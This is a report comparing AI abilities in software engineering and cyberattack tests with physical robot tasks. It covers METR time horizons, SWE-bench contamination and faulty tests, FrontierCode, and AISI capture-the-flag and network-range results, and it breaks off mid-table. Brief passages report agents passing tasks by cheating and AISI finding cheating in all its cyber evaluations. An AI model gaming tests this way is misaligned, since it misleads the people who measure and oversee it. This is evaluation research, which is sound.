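# Where current AI systems are strong and weak: coding and cybersecurity versus tasks that require physical action

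## Terms and measures needed to compare AI abilities

In late 2026, the most capable AI systems are far better at computer work than at physical work. They write most of the code at some leading AI laboratories and can break into hardened simulated company networks without human help, but they cannot reliably load a dishwasher. Comparing these abilities requires a few terms and some simple arithmetic.

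### Software agents and robots

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Most are language models, which are programs trained on enormous amounts of text (and usually images) to produce text in reply to a request. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, whose developers sell access but don't release the trained parameters. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

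On its own, a language model only returns text. It becomes an agent when it acts in steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser, and sees the result of each step before taking the next. The software that makes this possible is the harness, which some researchers call a scaffold. It passes the model's commands to the tools, returns their output, and supplies memory and instructions. A test score therefore reflects the model and the harness together. The harness's effect varies. METR (2026), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures what AI agents can do, found mostly small differences when it ran the same models on its old and new testing software, though two of the five did significantly better on the old. Speed can change more. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra together with a new harness for its coding agent Codex, the pair finished tasks on websites 1.9 times as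 fast as the previous model and harness.

A robot policy is a trained program that turns sensor readings into robot movements. It has to issue motor commands many times a second while the scene in front of the camera changes, whereas a language model can take a minute to answer and still give a good answer. One common design, the vision-language-action model, maps camera images and a verbal instruction ("put the cup in the sink") to movements. Developers often make one by taking a language model that handles images and training it further on recordings of robots.

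The two have begun to overlap. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Claude Fable 5.2 beat most purpose-built robot-control systems on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-arm robot. Anthropic also showed film of the model controlling real robots that solved a puzzle cube and unscrewed a bottle cap. A simulator score and a film are weak guides to how often the model would succeed with real dishes.

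Comparisons of physical ability need to separate navigation, locomotion and manipulation. Navigation means moving a vehicle or robot through space to a goal, as a driverless taxi does. Locomotion means moving the body itself, such as keeping a two-legged robot upright on stairs. Manipulation means grasping, moving, fitting or handling objects in other ways, as in loading a dishwasher. Good results in navigation are poor evidence about manipulation, and vice versa, because a car must avoid touching anything except the road, while manipulation requires contact with objects.

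Robot tests also differ in whether they measure transfer, which is success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that robots running Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 succeeded 96% of the time at sorting parts during actual production at Mercedes-Benz. That manipulation result does not by itself show how the robots would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen. Some impressive robots are teleoperated, meaning that a person steers them remotely. Their success shows what the arms and grippers can do but does not test the policy.

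### The jagged profile

People who work with AI often call this unevenness "jagged". The term comes from a 2023 study of how AI affected knowledge workers' productivity, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that whether AI could do a task did not line up with how hard people thought it was. Ethan Mollick, one of those colleagues, recounts in his One Useful Thing essay *The Shape of AI* how the group came to write of a "Jagged Frontier". The roboticist Hans Moravec had already described such unevenness in 1988, when he noted that machines needed relatively little computation for high-level reasoning and a great deal for low-level perception.

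Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, define a jaggedness index that measures how unevenly a model performs across tasks. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score and divide by the human standard deviation (the typical spread of people's scores). They cap the result, for example at 3 in either direction, to limit the effect of any one extreme task. The index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks. Their worked example uses two tasks, which is enough only to illustrate the method. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above human experts on a mathematics contest and 1.02 below the human average on visual puzzles, which gives an index of 1.5. The index for its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, was 0.91 because its visual score had risen closer to its mathematics score.

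Under this definition, a model that is equally bad at everything compared with humans scores zero, because jaggedness measures mismatch with the human pattern of abilities rather than overall ability. The definition is less useful for everyday physical tasks, where robots with very different abilities can get the same score. If adults loaded a dishwasher correctly 99% of the time, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, a robot that succeeded 90% of the time would be nine standard deviations below average. It would hit the cap, as would a robot that succeeded 10% of the time. Plain success rates are more informative for chores that nearly everyone can do.

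Mollick cares about the valleys because one weak ability can hold up a whole job. He cites a project in which researchers used an AI system to redo a full issue of Cochrane reviews (large syntheses of medical studies) in two days, work that would have taken people about twelve years. The system could not email authors to ask for unpublished data, so the job still needed a person.

### The time horizon

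Percentage scores on different tests have no common unit. METR therefore measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An AI agent's time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds a stated share of the time, usually 50% or 80%.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure with 170 tasks, nearly all from software and machine-learning work. A nine-minute task asks for a bug fix in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour one asks for a large speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies. Professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length. Agents then tried each task about eight times. The researchers marked every attempt as a success or a failure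 and fitted a logistic curve to each agent's record, an S-shaped line that runs from near-certain success on short tasks down towards zero on long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, H is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the probability of success is one half. The base-2 logarithms measure the gap between t and H in doublings. Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, whether from one hour to two or from ten to twenty.

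METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon (H) of about 12 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). This example assumes, for illustration, an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, which is three doublings below H. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386, so 3b = 1.386 and b is about 0.46. The curve then gives a success rate of about 39% for a 24-hour task, which is one doubling above H, and 93% for a 15-minute task, which is about 5.6 doublings below H.

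Uncertainty in H affects these predictions more than the assumed 80% horizon does. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons in earlier models. With a ratio of five, b would be 0.60 and the two predictions would be 36% and 97%. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's H ran from 5 to 66 hours, which puts the prediction for a 24-hour task anywhere between 26% and 66% if b stays at 0.46. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could shift the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. METR had also timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its enlarged 228-task collection, and estimated the rest.

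The shape of the curve is in doubt for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes, but the assumption held fairly well outside that range. An advance from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. The 93% figure for a 15-minute task falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, so it is best read as a rough estimate.

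A 12-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so an agent's chance of success on any one of them may be higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 has a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for people new to a project, such as freelancers, rather than for experienced colleagues. On METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix the same issues.

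The largest limit is the choice of tasks. All of them are verifiable, meaning that a program can check the result quickly and automatically, but much valuable work can't be checked this way. In November 2026, METR added some tasks that call for judgment, including one in which models had to design new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

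The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to its difficulty for AI when comparing different kinds of tasks. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) includes the objection that AI systems fail at some simple problems of spatial reasoning or intuitive physics that people solve quickly. A 12-hour time horizon, for example, doesn't imply that an agent can load a dishwasher, even though that takes a person only a few minutes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving, and found similar growth from very different starting levels. A time horizon therefore means very little unless the field is specified.

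### How errors compound

Long tasks are hard partly because there are more chances to fail. If a task has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of completing all of them is pⁿ. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% of the time at 99.9% reliability.

The same formula also gives the number of steps an agent can manage at a fixed overall success rate. If the error rate per step is ε and the overall success rate is q, that number is roughly −ln(q)/ε. For a 50% chance of success, an error rate of 1% allows about 69 steps and a rate of 0.1% about 693. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses this relation to connect two seemingly contradictory pictures of AI progress, a per-step error rate that slowly approaches zero and a time horizon that grows exponentially.

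The formula assumes constant, independent errors, which is too simple to fit METR's data. Under that assumption, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues measured a quarter to a sixth. Real success rates therefore fall more gradually with task length than the formula implies, as expected if an agent always fails some tasks of a given length and always completes others, as GPT-5 does.

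Retries and error correction also break the independence assumption. Suppose an agent notices every failed step and gets one more try, as reliable as the first. Reliability per step rises from 99% to 99.99%, and success over 100 steps from 37% to 99%. Some of the progress in agents seems to have come this way. When Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts, they attributed 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4 to repeating an action that had already failed, but only 2 of 32 failures by o1, a later OpenAI model. A second try helps only if the agent can see the mistake and undo it, which is easy for code that fails a test but not for a dropped glass. It also doesn't help if the same misunderstanding causes both attempts to fail.

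Some jobs are not a chain of dependent steps. If the 96% success rate at Mercedes-Benz is per part, the robot has about even odds of sorting 17 parts in a row without a mistake, but putting one part in the wrong bin does not affect the next. A success rate far too low for a long chain of dependent steps may therefore be good enough for sorting.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Scored tests give every model the same tasks, which makes them the best tool for comparing models and tracking change over time, but they cannot show that a high scorer will do a job well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. Simulated attacks on a cyber range, a simulated computer network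 for testing attack or defence, can show that an agent can complete an intrusion from start to finish. They do not show how often it would succeed against a real company with alert defenders. Robot trials give success rates for particular objects in a particular room, often from few attempts. The results cannot be applied to other rooms without testing whether the robot's performance transfers.

Controlled trials with people measure uplift, meaning how much better or faster people do a task with AI than without it. Random assignment lets researchers attribute the difference to the AI. The same design can compare two models. In the pilot behind METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants with the newer Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that participants with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This gives a causal estimate of a 1.8-times speed-up,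 but only for one programming task.

Company records cover large amounts of real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. But staff choose which tasks to give the agents, and those choices change as the models improve, so part of such a rise may come from a change in the mix of tasks. Records of driverless cars and working robots have a similar weakness, because operators choose the streets and factories where they are used. Incident reports show that a kind of harm has happened at least once, and sometimes how it happened. They can't be used to calculate how often it happens, because nobody counts the uses that go without incident and an unknown share of incidents never becomes public.

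## Scored tests of software engineering

Software is unusually easy to score because programmers already write tests for their own work. These are short programs that run a piece of code and check that the result is right. Researchers can reuse them to grade AI agents, and much of the evidence that AI is good at software engineering comes from benchmarks (standard sets of scored problems) that work this way.

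### From a bug report to a score

The best-known benchmark of this kind is SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023 and takes its problems from 12 open-source projects written in the programming language Python. Each project keeps its code in a repository, a shared store that records every past change. A user who finds a bug describes it in an issue. A programmer then writes a fix and submits it as a pull request, which usually includes new tests that show the bug is gone. A maintainer, one of the people responsible for the project's code, reviews the request and merges the fix if it is good enough.

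SWE-bench gives the agent the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The agent must write its own code change without seeing the tests. One problem comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. A user had called one of its functions to find the numbers that, raised to the fifth power, leave the same remainder as 289 when divided by 17. The function left out zero, which is a solution because 289 is 17 squared and so leaves no remainder. The agent must find the function among the project's files, work out why it misses this case and correct it.

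OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes how the grading program then applies the agent's change and runs two sets of tests. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. Tests in the second set already pass on the old code and should still pass after the change, so they catch a fix that breaks something else. The agent gets credit only if every test in both sets passes. This makes scoring easy and identical for every model, but the original programmers wrote the tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject a different fix that is just as good.

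### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the unfair problems. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies soon routinely reported their scores on it when they announced models. By February 2026 the best score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI then stopped reporting its scores and advised other developers to do the same.

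OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first being that many of the tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. One problem's tests, for example, require a function named "get_annotation", a name the issue never mentions, so a working fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, including the SymPy problem, the tests checked for things the issue did not ask for. The original SymPy pull request fixed three bugs and its tests cover all three, but the agent is told about only one.

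The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, although the news site The Decoder reported it as a share of the whole benchmark. It is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If all the other problems were sound, an agent with no inside knowledge could score at most about 84%. A score of 80.9% leaves about 95 problems unsolved, so faulty tests could explain most of the remaining failures.

The second reason is contamination, which means that the models' training data included the problems or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the problem description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had learned the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up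 to 15 turns about each problem. All three reproduced some of the original fixes or problem descriptions in detail. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview did so for one problem when the prompt contained only its ID.

Faulty tests lower scores while contamination raises them, so it is unclear whether 80.9% is too high or too low. Small differences between leading models mean little because they may only reflect how many of the answers each model has memorized. The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make its rivals look better. That is a reason to read the announcement carefully, but the published examples are specific and include OpenAI's own model. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, where the same questioning found fewer and milder cases of contamination.

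### Whether a maintainer would merge the change

A change can pass every test and still be bad code. For example, it might duplicate an existing function or ignore the project's naming rules. According to the summary *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026), METR found that maintainers rejected half of the changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because the code was poor or broke the projects' conventions. At that rate, an agent that scored 80% on the tests would produce acceptable changes for only about 40% of problems. This measure is a little harsh on agents, because maintainers reject some human work too, and human authors can normally revise a change after the first review.

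FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to measure directly whether models can write good code. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that this is still an open question, while models have already shown they can write correct code. Each task gives the agent one difficult issue from a real open-source project. The grading combines hidden tests with a rubric that maintainers wrote (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*). The rubric covers correct behaviour, damage to existing features, clean style and the project's own conventions.

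Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0, a software engineering test, on 27 October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on the same test at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

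Scores drop from about 81% on SWE-bench Verified to 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, but FrontierCode has harder issues as well as stricter grading, and the two scores come from different models. The drop therefore does not measure how much AI-written code is correct but unacceptable. The people who write rubrics, like those who write hidden tests, also cannot foresee every good solution. The FrontierCode score is still a useful corrective to the older scores, because it shows that the best agents fall short about half the time on hard problems when the standards are close to those of a working project.

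### Time horizons from 2025 to late 2026

METR's original time-horizon results, from March 2025, showed that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a roughly 3.3-fold increase each year.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of the measure, which expanded the collection to 228 tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Most of the removed and revised tasks had confusing instructions or faulty scoring, or let agents pass by cheating. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

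The new tasks changed the results for existing models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. As a result, horizons since 2023 appeared to double every 131 days (confidence interval 107 to 161) instead of every 165. Since 2024, they appeared to double every 89 days, but the doubling time for the whole period since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. The estimated pace of progress therefore depends on the starting year and, to a lesser extent, on the choice of tasks.

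The 80% horizons are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), by a user of the forum LessWrong, relays METR's figures for o3 and GPT-5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the figure for Opus 4.5, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the figure for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026. The table lists them beside the 50% horizons, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets.

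| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, version 1.1 | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 min (2.5 to 10.3 min) | 3.5 min (1.6 to 6.9 min) | – |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min (48 min to 2 h 45 min) | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min (1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min) | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min (1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min) | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | 27 min |
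| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | about 12 h (5 to 66 h) | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | – | about 16 h | 4 h |

The 80% figures for o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 refer to the original tasks. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, so its current version 1.1 figures for the first four models may differ slightly from these.

From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on the original tasks tripled, while the 80% horizon rose by only seven minutes. Opus 4.5 could sometimes complete much longer tasks, but it was barely more reliable on short ones. Mythos Preview then reached four hours at 80%, which suggests a large gain in reliability within months, although part of the difference may come from the change in tasks.

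By then METR was running out of hard tasks. Since May 2026, it has said on its website that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from March 2026, a METR researcher withdrew a recent forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, because progress in February alone had made it look too low.

On 20 November 2026, METR updated its measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. The week-long figure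 is probably rougher than the earlier ones, since timing several skilled people on such long tasks is slow and expensive, and METR had already relied mostly on estimates for eight-hour tasks.

### Tasks that need judgment

The models did worse on the new tasks that have no automatic check. METR's staff did not find the models' designs for tests of AI useful, and the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Newsroom America reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. This seems at odds with the finding that none of the designs was useful, and Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar. The safest reading is that the best designs have come close to METR's standard but are not yet good enough for its staff to use.

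METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. Human graders are slow and disagree with one another, and ratings such as "borderline" have no natural unit for measuring a doubling. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore little evidence of how fast judgment is improving. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives a reason to expect slower progress in judgment. The three measures on which it found an acceleration are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use those checks to train models by trial and error.

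### Criticisms of METR's chart

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time-horizon chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He objects partly that the tasks are unrealistic, and draws much of his evidence from METR's own description of them. The tasks are scored automatically, which limits how open-ended they can be. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with others, it rarely has to manage a scarce resource, and its mistakes seldom have serious consequences.

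METR agrees that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. So an agent with a 40-hour horizon is not equivalent to an employee who can work unsupervised for a week. Naam makes the same point with records from OpenAI and Google, which show that agents have far shorter horizons on everyday research work than on METR's tasks.

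But "almost nothing" goes too far, because an unrealistic test can still show that one model is much better than another at the same work. The chart can also understate what agents do when a job is long but very precisely specified. The METR researcher who withdrew the 24-hour forecast pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions). These jobs would take people weeks or months, and the agents did them imperfectly but better than their measured time horizons suggested.

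Witkin also complains that the people whose working times define the scale are a very small and biased sample of the METR authors' peers. METR says that it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, and that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. These credentials show that they were competent but don't address the size of the sample, and the university figure suggests that they are not typical programmers.

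METR treats its average of successful human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026) also took account of failed attempts in a re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. This is probably because people who fail a task would have needed longer to finish it, so leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is. ErnestScribbler also calculated that a consistent error in the human times as large as the typical difference between individuals would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours.

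The growth rate is much more reliable. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that makes all tasks look too long or too short by the same factor does not affect how fast the horizon grows. An error that varies with difficulty would affect it. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look too short and the chart would understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data needed to do so.

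After METR published its result for Mythos Preview, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the main problem with generative AI has always been reliability. He also noted that there are no results for 95% or 99% success. METR answers that measuring a 99% horizon would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks would distort the result. If the scoring were faulty on just 2% of tasks, for example, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects the same at higher success rates.

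This answer addresses the trend but not Marcus's point about the level. Someone who could accept only one failure in five would have trusted Opus 4.5 with a task of 27 minutes, not one of nearly five hours. How much that matters depends on how much harm a failure would do. A 50% success rate may be quite useful to a programmer with good tests, who can discard a bad attempt and run the agent again, but it would be useless for unchecked changes to a live payment system. Marcus also attributes much of the recent progress to the software tools around the models rather than to the models themselves. If he is right, that affects forecasts but not how capable today's agents are.

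Task length is a poor measure of difficulty between about 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly harder for the models. Horizons that allow for this predict the models' results better. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes in early 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour two years later, so part of that fifteenfold rise was easier to achieve than it looks. Today's 50% horizons are far above this range, so the problem does not explain the growth of 2026. It does affect the 80% horizons of o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which all lie between 20 and 27 minutes. In that range, a small change in a model's success rate can move its horizon by many minutes. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots beside each estimate to show such problems.

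### Time horizons outside software

METR's 2025 comparison across fields used nine benchmarks, including computer use (working with ordinary programs through the screen), driving and simulated robot arms. Time horizons (the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI system can complete with 50% reliability) differed more than a hundredfold.

A field a hundredfold behind software is about 6.6 doublings behind. With a doubling every seven months, it would reach software's present level in almost four years. With a doubling every 3.6 months, it would take two years. Both figures assume that the field improves as fast as software, and the comparison gives little reason to expect that of robots in particular.

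The comparison is also out of date. The longest software horizon in mid-2025 was around two hours, and it has since grown about twentyfold, to roughly a working week. Unless horizons in the other fields grew as fast, the gaps are now wider. METR has not published newer figures for all nine benchmarks, but it still expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

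Human working time is an especially awkward scale for physical tasks. Picking up a cup takes a person a second or two, so a robot that did it perfectly would still have a very short time horizon if the benchmark contained nothing longer. Driving has the opposite problem, because a journey can last hours without getting harder. A driving horizon mostly measures how long the car can go without a serious error, whereas a software horizon measures how complicated a job the agent can finish.

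## Simulated attacks and other tests of hacking skill

Hacking is similar to programming, and researchers can score it as easily, by checking whether the agent obtained the protected data. They use three main kinds of test. An isolated challenge is a small puzzle that requires one skill. In vulnerability research, the agent looks for flaws in software that people use. A cyber range is closest to a real attack, because the agent must work through a whole network step by step. The fullest series of results comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models.

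### Isolated challenges

Most isolated challenges follow the format of capture-the-flag contests. The agent must retrieve a hidden piece of text, the "flag", from a deliberately flawed program or system. AISI has about 95 of these tasks and sorts them by the experience a person would need to solve them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists the levels as technical non-expert (a data analyst, for example), apprentice (one to three years in cybersecurity), practitioner (three to ten years) and expert (ten years or more).

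AI models succeeded at under 9% of apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks in 2023 and about half in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. No model completed an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

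AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon afterwards. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives the scores on expert tasks: 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. The top two models scored at least 16 percentage points higher than the other two. The gap between the top two is within the margin of error and smaller than the difference between AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview, so it doesn't establish which model is better.

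A high score on these puzzles is weak evidence that an agent could carry out an attack, which may take dozens of linked steps over days or weeks. The scores may also be somewhat too high. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may have come from shortcuts.

### Cyber time horizons

AISI uses its isolated challenges to estimate time horizons for hacking, much as METR does for software. It requires an 80% success rate and allows each attempt 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

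The estimated pace rose sharply within a few months. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time at eight months, or about a 2.8-fold increase each year. In February 2026, it revised the figure to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, or nearly a sixfold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* leaves open whether these results mark a faster trend or a single jump, and gives no new doubling time.

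One reason is that the tasks had become too easy. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. Without a limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but results under it understate what models can do for an attacker who is willing to pay for more tokens.

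The 4.7-month figure is fairly robust to the choice of models, since leaving out any one of them keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The human times are less reliable, because AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. AISI calculates from METR's data that software horizons doubled every 4.2 months over the same period. The two organisations therefore found a similar pace using different tasks, although both depend heavily on estimated times for their longest tasks.

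### Finding and exploiting flaws in real software

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the software should prevent, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability. Finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits are different skills, and an attacker who starts without a known vulnerability needs both.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it claimed a leap in both. It released the model only to selected organisations, for securing their own software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. That June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and found good support for the claim about exploits. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend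 since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The evidence about finding flaws is harder to interpret, because no benchmark of this skill in source code was still difficult enough to separate the best models. Epoch instead counted serious vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so the organisations were also searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money.

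The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly checked its code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than the earlier tools. The test was demanding, but it can't settle whether Mythos Preview is better, because the earlier tools may have left few flaws to find.

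In a comparison by the security company XBOW, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer vulnerabilities than Claude Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. But XBOW also found that giving an agent based on GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money. This agrees with Epoch's conclusion that the gain on a fixed budget is unclear. Epoch thinks the practical advantage comes more from fewer false alarms and better judgments of which flaws matter, which save people time.

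In the spring of 2026, early users of the new models still had to direct the models and check their results, as Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes. XBOW rated Mythos Preview only "mediocre" at judging whether commands were safe to run.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went considerably further in September. The security company Irregular tested it on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that ask a model to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous OpenAI model:

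| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to what is difficult for AI. The empty bottom row is still informative because it is one of the few recent hacking results in which the best model made no progress.

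### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 computers in four sections. The agent starts inside the network without any login details and has to reach a protected database. The route takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how AISI groups the steps into nine milestones to score partial progress. AISI planted the route, nobody defends the network, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms.

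Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. The table gives results for runs of up to 100 million tokens, including runs by two open-weight models.

| Model | Completed runs | Average steps, out of 32 |
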